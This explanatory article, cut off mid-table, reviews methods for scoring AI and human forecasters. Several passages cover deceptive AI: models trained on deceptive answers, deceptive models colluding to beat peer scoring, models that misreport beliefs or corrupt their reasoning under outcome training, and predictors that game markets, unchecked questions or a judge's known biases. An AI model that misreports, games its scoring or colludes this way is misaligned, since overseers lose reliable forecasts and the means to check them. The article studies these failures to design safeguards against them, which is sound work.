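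The Brier-based reward gives the model very little for attempting an answer that is unlikely to be right. A correct answer with stated probability p scores 2p − p², and a wrong one scores −p². If a guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model reports that probability honestly, it scores 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0. Adding a bonus of 1 for a correct answer raises the guess's average score to 0.11. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly.

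The final model has 8 billion parameters. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, after the original model's release, it had a better Brier score than an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that nobody has tested whether this success carries over to expert tournaments or real-money trading. Ye and colleagues applied the same training method to a different model. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one set of questions but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. They attribute the weak result to the model searching less for evidence after training, though they were also promoting a competing method.

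### Learning to look for evidence

In the experiments by Turtel and colleagues, the developers chose the news articles that the model read, but a real forecaster also has to find the evidence. Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet, which trains a model to search a dated news archive, read articles, run calculations, and then forecast. The model forecasts each question on several dates before the answer is known, so a single outcome can score several forecasts. The training set had only 1,028 events but 3,965 event-date pairs.

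Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet on 230 events from March to May 2026. Many of the events had more than two possible answers, so the researchers used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top answers from 41.6% to 50.5%. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model without this training, scored 0.624. On 343 events from a separate test called FutureX, AlphaBet's score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

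Training on several dates per event improved the forecasts, especially those made more than two weeks before the answer was known. A model trained on one date per event scored 0.668. Human crowds still forecast much better. AlphaBet's average log score was about 0.40 worse than the crowd's, so the crowd typically gave the actual outcome about one and a half times as much probability as AlphaBet did.

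Ye and colleagues tested what the model had learned by swapping the articles that the trained and untrained models had collected. When both read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. When a given model read the articles found by the trained model instead of those found by the untrained one, its score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. Even with no articles, the trained model was better by 0.035, so part of what it learned was to be less confident when it knew little.

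### Training on questions nobody can answer yet

The surest way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. At 20:00 it gives a model 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and makes forecasts, which the system stores. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates the Brier scores and updates the model.

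Han and colleagues trained three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. However, all 500 questions came from a single day, so they provide less evidence than 500 independent questions would. The models could also read betting sites during their searches and may have learned to copy the odds.

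The daily schedule also limits what the models can learn. On average, the system could not find answers to 35.65% of the questions when it checked, and it discarded them. These included questions about postponed or cancelled events and about results that websites were slow to publish. A model trained this way gets no feedback on these questions, or on any that take more than a day to resolve.

### Accurate scores and honest reports

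All of these experiments measured whether forecasts matched outcomes, but none measured whether the models reported what they believed, which would require an independent way to find out a model's beliefs. If a model's internal estimate was 60% but it habitually added 20 points to its forecast, and such events happened 80% of the time, training would reinforce the habit.

The experiments also gave the models no incentive to mislead. The test questions resembled the training questions, and the models' rewards did not depend on whether a reader acted on a forecast. Scoring by outcomes cannot penalize a careless or flattering answer to a question that never resolves, such as one about a minister's private intentions, so separate evidence is needed to show that a model answers such questions honestly.

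Rewarding a model for its final probability does not make its written reasoning reliable. Singh and colleagues found that ordinary training on outcomes corrupted the reasoning, and that the forecast followed from the reasoning only when they prevented the reward from changing the reasoning. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their well-calibrated models did not necessarily reason carefully about uncertainty. If an official receives a forecast from such a model with forty pages of analysis, the model's past scores are evidence that the probability is reliable, but the official still has to check the analysis separately.

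## Experiments that score forecasts against other forecasts

Some of the official's questions will never resolve. For example, nobody can check whether buying early kept bread prices down, because nobody can observe what prices would have been otherwise. Since the early 2000s, economists have designed ways to pay for honest answers to such questions by comparing each person's report with other people's. These methods are backed by theorems, but Lehmann (2025) reviewed more than 25 of them in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and concluded that it is too early to recommend them, because the evidence is sparse and participants rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. If the answer will eventually be known, Lehmann prefers a proper scoring rule, because a person's best report then doesn't depend on what other people say.

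### Paying people to agree

The simplest method pays two people if their answers match, which discourages them from using special knowledge. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph does better to label it just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards a report for how well it helps to predict other reports. Suppose the exporter is equally likely to be planning a ban or not. Each of two analysts has an 80% chance of seeing a worrying sign if a ban is planned and a 20% chance if it isn't. An analyst who sees one should put the chance that the other analyst did too at 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and an analyst who doesn't should put it at 32%. The ministry asks each analyst what they saw, converts the answer into a 68% or 32% forecast that the other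 analyst will report a worrying sign, and calculates the forecast's Brier score against what the other analyst reports.

If the second analyst is honest, a worried analyst expects a score of 0.22 from honesty and 0.35 from lying, where lower is better. Neither analyst gains by lying alone, which economists call an equilibrium. But if both always report a worrying sign, each scores 0.10, which is better than honesty and requires no work.

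People do find such strategies. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple game of this kind over many rounds. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. However, the game favoured fixed pay because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the ministry to know the 68% and 32% in advance. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The predictions earn a score for accuracy, and the answer earns

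ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore pays well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose a large group of analysts is honest and the exporter is planning a ban. Then 80% report a worrying sign, but the average prediction is only about 59%, so that answer earns 0.31 and the other loses 0.62. An analyst who saw a worrying sign does not know whether a ban is coming, but expects to earn 0.13 by reporting it and to lose 0.43 by denying it. Honesty is an equilibrium here too, but Lehmann notes that people can still earn at least as much by colluding.

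Most experimenters who tested the truth serum told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the method, so they mainly tested the effect of that assurance. The effect can be large. In a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, while others said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In another of their experiments, participants who saw only their running scores, with no assurance, still became less likely to claim they recognised made-up names. Lehmann objects that the assurance may be false, because honesty pays best only if other people are honest too.

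### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method for forecasters with good records. The organiser splits them into two groups and pays each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and forecast well, their own best estimate of the truth should also be a good guess at that median.

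In their first study, Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers could later be checked. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and Covid deaths in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, the five people closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five people closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts. The third group had a random prize draw. In the table, zero is the third group's average error, and more negative numbers mean smaller errors.

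| Basis for prizes | Participants | Median error, best guesses | Median error, whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, closeness to real outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal group's best guesses were about as accurate as those of the group competing on real outcomes (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the random-draw group. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group competing on real outcomes (p = 0.03) when the researchers scored each person's whole range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. These two groups spent about the same time on the survey.

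The tie on best guesses doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The mean errors were 0 for the random draw, −0.12 for reciprocal scoring and −0.18 for real outcomes, with a margin of error of about 0.13 on each difference. Reciprocal scoring could therefore have lost much of the benefit of scoring against real outcomes.

Lehmann also points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, not one another's. The study shows that ordinary people forecast better when paid to match a more skilled panel, but it doesn't show that equally skilled people forecast better when paid to match each other. It applies even less to the official's problem, where the AI system may know more than any available panel.

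The second study was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks estimating American Covid deaths with and without each of 13 policies. The teams did not communicate, but their estimates of how many lives each policy would save in 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83. Together they estimated that a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000.

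The teams also forecast actual death tolls, which can be checked, unlike the number of lives a policy would have saved if the government never adopted it. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the toll was just under 379,000, near the 75th percentile of their forecasts. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Evidence for their policy ranking is mixed. Later research supported their view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most actual US orders.

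Agreement between the teams could not have revealed the error in the death tolls. Suppose each forecaster's error has a shared part b and an independent personal part with standard deviation σ. Averaging n forecasters reduces the standard deviation of the personal part to σ/√n but leaves b unchanged. Two large teams can therefore agree almost perfectly while both are wrong by about b.

Karger and colleagues respond to four objections:

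- **Bias.** Forecasters might copy a bias they expect in the other team. The organiser can recruit people with a record of good calibration, so that nobody expects much bias.
- **Laziness.** Three forecasters who earn a prize only if they match could all answer "zero" without doing any research. This stops working if everyone knows that one of them always does the research, and expects research to lead to the same answer.
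- **Collusion.** Friends on different teams could agree on their answers. The organiser can keep team membership secret, use more than two teams, or compare each person with randomly chosen members of other teams.
- **Private information.** A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language does best to ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it. Large teams make this less likely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

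The last reply is weakest for the information the official most wants. If each team member has a 1% chance of finding the article, the whole team misses it 61% of the time. Even if one person finds it, the median barely changes unless that person convinces many teammates. In a survey after the second study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

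### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, tackle the problem of private information by letting later forecasters learn from earlier ones. Their market has five steps:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
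3. The final forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome.
4. A forecaster who moved the market from p to q receives r·ln(q/p) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
5. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

The payment is the average improvement in log score if the event happens with probability r, the final forecast. Someone who moves the market from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses 0.17 if it is 40%.

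The best report is whatever the forecaster expects r to be. A forecaster who reports honestly should expect later forecasters who learn from the report to hold the same belief on average, because nobody can predict which way new evidence will push a well-founded belief. But a forecaster might exaggerate to pull r in the same direction. The flat fees prevent most of this exaggeration by ensuring that at least k people with their own evidence make forecasts between each scored forecast and the end. The random closing time also prevents anyone from knowing that their forecast will be the last.

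Srinivasan and colleagues proved that the pull of an exaggerated report shrinks geometrically as k grows. By their formula, 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the pull within one percentage point when analysts' signs are right 80% of the time, but 149 are needed when the signs are right only 60% of the time.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to risk, and know that they all start with the same beliefs. It also assumes that their evidence is independent given the true answer, and that nobody's evidence is almost worthless or almost conclusive. If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on the previous one and all the scored payments are zero, so lazy agreement is unattractive. However, there could also be an equilibrium in which all forecasters swap "yes" and "no".

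Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market on people and called for others to do so. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij tested an earlier kind of self-resolving market and found that it was, on average, practically as accurate as otherwise identical ordinary markets. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether random closing and flat fees would prevent manipulation when traders have something to gain.

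Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, doubt that traders share starting beliefs. Suppose traders fall into two camps that disagree about how the world works and ignore each other's forecasts. If the final forecaster comes from the first camp, members of the second are paid according to beliefs they reject, so they have reason to misreport. Brown and McCormick also worry that in anonymous markets, one person could make all of the last k trades and provide no independent evidence.

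Exchanging probabilities can also fail to combine what people know, even when everyone is honest. *Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to wheat prices. Suppose a price rise has three equally likely explanations: a planned export ban, a port strike or hoarding. One analyst has ruled out a strike and another has ruled out hoarding, so together they could be certain that a ban is coming, but each reports a 50% chance of a ban. They both stay at 50% if they assume that they have the same evidence, and might settle on about 69% if they are unsure how much their evidence overlaps.

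Osipov and Osipov suggest adding a chat to a self-resolving market so that people can share the evidence itself. The market uses play money, and its final price sets the odds of a random draw that decides who wins. They give a theoretical argument that this would lead participants to share what they know.

### Scoring language models with a weaker model

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A scorer, which can be a much weaker model, estimates the probability of one model's answer (the target) before and after reading another's (the source). The source earns

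ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

added up over all the targets and scorers. If reading the source raises the scorer's probability for the target's exact words from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the source earns ln 10, or 2.3.

Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that honest answers and honest scoring form an equilibrium when models share the same prior probabilities for one another's answers. In that case, no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. The average score measures how much information one answer carries about another, and distorting an honest answer can reduce that information but not increase it. If the models' priors differ, the result still holds approximately for large groups whose priors come from the same population.

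The peer-scoring method was tested on 37,079 exam-style questions from 85 subjects, with the correct answers used only to measure the results. In the training experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was first made less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. It was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the scorer had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model. Four copies of one model wrote the answers that the method compared, and only one copy was instructed to deceive, so most of the peers were honest.

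A second experiment tested whether the scores could distinguish models told to be honest from models told to deceive. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scorer relies more on the source because it cannot work out the answer itself, so a misleading source harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

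Identifying models instructed to deceive is easier than identifying correct answers. The next table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Parameters in the scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

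With the two largest scorers, correct answers tended to get slightly lower peer scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues reply that correlations with a yes/no measure are always low. When they averaged scores within each subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.50 overall. It was above 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology, near zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Their reply doesn't explain why wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger scorers. They suggest trying several scorers on questions with known answers and keeping the best, so the method still needs some questions whose answers can be checked.

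A smaller scorer is not always better. In comparisons between an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions. The 81% result came from a scorer larger than the models it scored.

Collusion is a more serious problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three scored higher. A 360-million-parameter scorer still scored the honest models higher when two of the four were deceptive, and gave mixed results with three. Qiu and colleagues also found that small scorers worked on evenly split groups of honest and deceptive models from different families, and on a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human approval. They acknowledge that their theorems cover only a model that deceives alone.

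### When the predictor knows more than its peers

An AI system that knows more than everyone else is the hardest case for all these methods. If it has good evidence that an export ban is 80% likely while everyone else believes 50%, reciprocal scoring rewards it for saying 50%.

The self-resolving market does better only if later forecasters respond to the system's report in the right way. If they ignore it and the market returns to 50%, an honest forecast of 80% loses 0.22. If they trust it completely and repeat its forecast, an honest 80% earns 0.19, but a forecast of either 99% or 1% earns 0.64, so the system does best by reporting near-certainty in either direction. The theorem rules out both cases by assuming that later forecasters can infer the evidence behind each report and have enough evidence of their own. The official may not have access to such forecasters. Adding more AI systems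 helps only if they make different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones.

Qiu and colleagues argue that their method can reward better knowledge, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. But the source earns credit only if the weak scorer can infer those mistakes from the source's answer. If most peers make the same mistake, an answer that repeats it may help the scorer more than the correct one. Checking a few randomly chosen answers against reality would help expose shared mistakes.

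### Contradictions that show at once

Consistency checks compare a forecaster's answers with each other instead of with anyone else's, and they can expose some mistakes before the outcome is known. Suppose the system gives a 70% chance that the exporter will ban wheat sales and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it won't, for a total of 115%. Someone could sell the system two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay $1 if correct. At the system's own odds, the bets would sell for a total of $1.15, but the seller would have to pay out only $1 whatever happened.

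The official also knows that the two forecasts will score worse than a consistent pair. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 62.5% and 37.5%. If there is a ban, the total squared error falls from 0.2925 to 0.28125. If there isn't, it falls from 0.7925 to 0.78125. The improvement is the same in both cases, so the official can make the correction without waiting for the outcome.

Other checks use different rules of probability. A ban by June must be at least as likely as a ban by March. If a ban has an 80% chance, and prices have a 60% chance of rising if there is one, the chance of both must be 48%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and other colleagues measured violations of such rules by the profit a trader could make from them. They found that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores.

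These checks work even on questions that never resolve, but they can only show that something is wrong. A developer can make a model's forecasts consistent without giving it any new knowledge, and even perfectly consistent forecasts can be far from the truth. The Covid teams' median forecast for 2021 could have passed every such check, even though deaths had reached nearly three times that forecast by September.

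## Methods for answers that arrive late or cost too much to check

Some questions can be answered only slowly or at great expense. Suppose the ministry asks the AI system how likely each of 1,000 foreign warehouses is to hold as much wheat as its owner reports. Inspectors could visit any warehouse but not all of them, so the ministry can cut the cost by checking a random sample. If a forecast is about 2040, spending more won't reveal the answer today, but the ministry can shorten the wait by scoring forecasts of earlier events or of the verdict a judge will give before then.

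### Checking a random sample

Suppose the ministry inspects each warehouse with probability q. If it inspects, it multiplies the forecast's score by 1/q, and if it doesn't, the forecast scores zero. A forecast that would earn a score of S under full inspection then has an expected score of

q × S/q + (1 − q) × 0 = S

Every possible report has the same expected score as before, so a strictly proper rule still rewards honesty. Only the noise grows.

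With q = 0.05, the ministry inspects 50 of the 1,000 warehouses and counts each score twenty times. Suppose it pays $1 × (1 − Brier score) for each warehouse, and the forecaster gives well-founded forecasts of 80% or 20%. If the warehouses are independent, the forecaster expects $840 whether the ministry inspects all of them or only 50, but inspecting only 50 raises the standard deviation of the payment from about $8 to about $34. Drawing exactly 50 is better than making a separate 5% draw for each warehouse, which would raise the standard deviation to about $121 because the number of inspections would vary.

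By the two-standard-error test, fifty inspections are enough to distinguish this forecaster from one who always says 50%, but too few if the forecaster's evidence supports only 70% or 30%. Fifty inspections would measure the forecaster's average accuracy just as well if there were 100,000 warehouses, because the precision depends on the number inspected rather than the share. The method therefore suits an AI system that can answer thousands of questions. But the inspections provide little information about any particular answer. If the system deliberately gave false answers about ten of the 1,000 warehouses, the sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

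The predictor must not be able to tell which answers the ministry will check. If it assigns a warehouse a chance c of inspection, its expected score there is S × c/q. Honest reporting is still best for any c above zero, but the reward for accuracy shrinks with c. If the predictor can predict that inspectors will never visit remote ports, its forecasts for warehouses there won't affect its expected score, so it has no incentive to research them or report honestly. The ministry should therefore collect every forecast before drawing the sample. It can still inspect suspicious warehouses more often, as long as every warehouse has some chance of inspection and the ministry divides each score by that warehouse's actual chance.

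### Forecasting which studies will replicate

Scientific replications are expensive, so researchers have tried forecasting the results of many while running only a few. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the organisers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. Payoffs on the two randomly drawn studies counted 8.5 times as much, because each of the 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being drawn. Without the random draw, traders would have had reason to ignore any study likely to end up in the middle.

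Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced. The prices clearly contained some information, but two random draws provide almost no evidence of how accurate the prices were for the 17 studies in the middle.

A much larger project, the US defence research programme SCORE, planned to forecast about 3,000 research claims and replicate only about 5% of them (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). Two teams collected human forecasts. Replication Markets used trading and surveys, and the other team used structured group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that only 37 replications, covering about 1% of the papers, were available to check the two teams' forecasts. The trading team classified 73% correctly and the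 discussion team 68%. With 37 checks, each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so the results can't show which method is better.

### Predicting slow judgments

Answers are often expensive to check because checking takes an expert's time. A predictor can then forecast what the expert would conclude, while the expert investigates only a few of the questions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to do this with machine learning in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They collected about 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people, who either compared rough numerical estimates or judged whether politicians' statements were true. Each person answered within seconds and could then revise the answer over several minutes. The algorithms had to predict the final, slow answers. In some tests, they trained on data with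 97% of the slow answers removed.

| Method of predicting slow answers | Mean squared error, estimates | Mean squared error, political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm, all training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, 97% of slow answers removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Predicting the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

Removing nearly all the slow answers did little harm, but this result is less promising than it looks because the fast and slow answers were much alike. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test because it was too small for algorithms to learn from the wording of the questions, and because differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The last row of the table shows that knowing the truth and stating it with confidence was a worse way to predict people than saying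 50% every time, which is a warning for anyone who uses human verdicts as answers.

The research organisation Ought ran the project with Oxford researchers and had hoped it would help train fast AI systems to imitate careful human deliberation. The project's data-collection app has since closed, according to Ought's page *Predicting Slow Judgments*. The same line of research inspired a trial with human forecasters, which *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes in detail.

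In that trial, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's laws had favoured industrialization more than those of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first guess. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about each claim after about 45 minutes of research, without knowing which ones she would investigate. She drew eight of the ten at random and spent six hours researching them.

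The forecasters came from two groups. One had 19 people, recruited mainly through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting, and their average forecast scored about as well as giving 70% to something that then happens. The other group was online crowdworkers, whose average forecast scored about as badly as giving 5% to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's first guesses scored about as badly as the crowdworkers' average forecast. Forecasts from the first group cost 20% more per question than asking her directly and provided about 72% as much information per dollar.

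The organisers called the trial an exploration, not a rigorous experiment. They added the crowdworkers afterwards and did not tell them who would judge the claims. The 95% error bands for the two groups overlapped for most of the trial. The trial also checked eight claims out of ten, so it barely tested a method meant to check very few. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that the forecasters had predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions poorly in two smaller, earlier trials.

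The organisers also worried that the forecasts may have been partly self-fulfilling, because Van Nostrand read the forecasters' evidence, with their opinions removed, before she reached her conclusions. They were also concerned that the most valuable questions might be the hardest to delegate. In their example, a crowd predicting a venture capitalist's decisions could say "no investment" every time and be right in 99 cases out of 100, but miss the one investment that mattered.

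### Signposts for distant outcomes

A forecast about 2050 can't be scored for decades, and a forecaster who bets on it has money tied up until then. One response is to score predictions of earlier events that would change the long-run forecast. A good event for this purpose has both a reasonable chance of happening and a large effect on the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the exporter will stop selling wheat abroad by 2050. A severe fall in groundwater by 2030 has a 20% chance and would raise the forecast to 30%; otherwise the forecast would drop to 5%. Learning whether the fall happened would improve the expected Brier score of the long-run forecast by 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01, or 11% of the greatest possible improvement, 0.09. Asking about a revolution that has a 1% chance and would raise the forecast to 80% would gain only about half as much, even though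 a revolution would change the forecast more than a fall in groundwater would.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to find signposts for whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, their team at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability of extinction, named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability, and estimated what it would be if each event happened. The interviewers usually traced a path through several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, which produced a tree of conditional forecasts. Question writers then turned the events into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria.

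Eight forecasters, seven of them officially superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Nine of the 13 new questions tested were more informative than any of the ten popular AI questions taken from forecasting sites for comparison. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

Even so, the best question removed only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The best question for 2030 removed 3.6%. It asked whether AI systems would deprive many people of rights or resources, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best popular question removed 0.3%.

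These figures measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which could differ from how much they should. The sample was small, and the forecasters made some of their estimates in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, once questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether people update as they said they would. That would expose a forecaster who said they would move from 5% to 30% and then moved to 6%, but it wouldn't show whether 30% or 6% was right. A predictor can also forecast groundwater very well and still be wrong about how it will affect exports in 2050. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive and suggests supplementing accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring.

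### Scoring against a later judge

The ministry could also get the answers later from a better-informed judge, such as a stronger AI model or a panel of experts with access to opened archives. As with any source of answers, a proper scoring rule would then reward predicting the judge's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

Suppose a stronger model will review the records of all 1,000 warehouses next year, and that it wrongly calls 10% of full warehouses short and 10% of short warehouses full. If a predictor is scored against the model's verdicts and believes a warehouse is 80% likely to be full, it should report 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The ministry can recover the 80% from this report if it knows the error rates. It can also correct the score, as Gordon and colleagues describe for noisy answers constructed from other forecasters' reports. With these error rates, the corrected Brier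 score is 1.125 times the score against the verdict, minus 0.125 times the score against the opposite verdict. On average this equals the score against the truth, so the predictor does best by reporting 80%.

The correction works only if the predictor can't foresee which verdicts will be wrong. If it knows that the model always accepts certificates from a certain auditor who signs false ones, the forecast with the best expected score for an empty warehouse with such a certificate is close to 100%. A commenter on the Van Nostrand trial similarly objected that forecasters who think the evaluator is biased gain nothing by saying so. The organisers suggested also asking forecasters for their own beliefs, and listening to those who predict the evaluator well but disagree with her. However, nobody scores those beliefs, so the forecasters have no incentive to make them accurate.

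*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, analyses juror bias in markets that help divide donations among open-source software projects. Traders bet on how much credit a jury would give each project. If well-informed traders know the jurors' bias, the price settles at the project's true value plus that bias. The paper proposes hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends, so that traders can't predict the bias and the price stays at the true value. This would hide one juror's preferences, but not a bias that most potential jurors share, such as overrating famous projects. In some of the markets, volatile prices or a payment from an outsider can also trigger a jury review, so traders may guess which bets the jury will settle.

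Results from SCORE suggest that the difference between verdicts and truth matters for AI systems. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested systems designed to predict experts' assessments of whether studies would replicate. The systems matched the experts' judgments modestly well but failed to distinguish the studies that replicated from those that did not. In a later contest run by the Center for Open Science, teams received past replication results as training data. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat the 0.25 Brier score of an uninformed forecast. All 15 teams beat it in the second round, and eight of 15 did in the third, which had only 41 studies. These counts use each team's best model, so they somewhat overstate the teams' performance.

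Later judges can be much more accurate than earlier ones. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* reports that accuracy on a hidden test set rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds in which experts audited disputed claims. But a stronger model may have the same blind spots as the predictor, especially if one developer trained both on similar data. It may also have read the predictor's published analysis, much as Van Nostrand read her forecasters' evidence.

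The ministry can remove the reward for predicting the judge's mistakes by combining the judge with random inspections. It scores all 1,000 forecasts against the model's verdicts and inspects 50 warehouses. For each of the 50, it subtracts the score against the verdict from the score against the inspection, multiplies the result by twenty, and adds this to the forecast's score. For the empty warehouse with the false certificate, a forecast of 100% has a Brier penalty of 0 against the verdict and a 5% chance of an extra penalty of 20, so its expected penalty is 1. An honest forecast of 0% has a penalty of 1 against the verdict and a 5% chance of a reduction of 20, so its expected penalty is 0.

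The combination also gives a more precise estimate than inspections alone. With 50 inspections alone, the standard error of the 80% forecaster's average lead over a 50% forecaster is 0.034. Adding verdicts that are wrong 10% of the time reduces it to about 0.027, and verdicts wrong 2% of the time reduce it to about 0.014. The method depends on inspections that reveal the truth. If the question is why the exporter imposed a ban, the most expensive check available may be another panel's opinion, and the predictor will then score best by forecasting that panel's opinion.

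## Weather and protein structure, where AI predictors were accepted on their record

Weather forecasters and biologists now rely on AI systems whose calculations nobody can follow step by step. Forecast centres adopted AI weather models because the models predicted later measurements better than physics-based ones. Biologists adopted AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, because its predictions matched later experiments.

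### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

The Brier score grades yes/no forecasts, but a weather centre also forecasts quantities such as temperature. It usually produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the centre is. The standard score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that the CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better.

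Suppose an ensemble of three forecasts for a wheat-growing region gives 30, 32 and 34°C, and the temperature turns out to be 33°C.

| Thresholds | Forecast chance of staying at or below | Did it stay below? | Squared error | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 32°C | 1/3 | No | 1/9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 32 to 33°C | 2/3 | No | 4/9 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 33 to 34°C | 2/3 | Yes | 1/9 | 1 | 0.11 |

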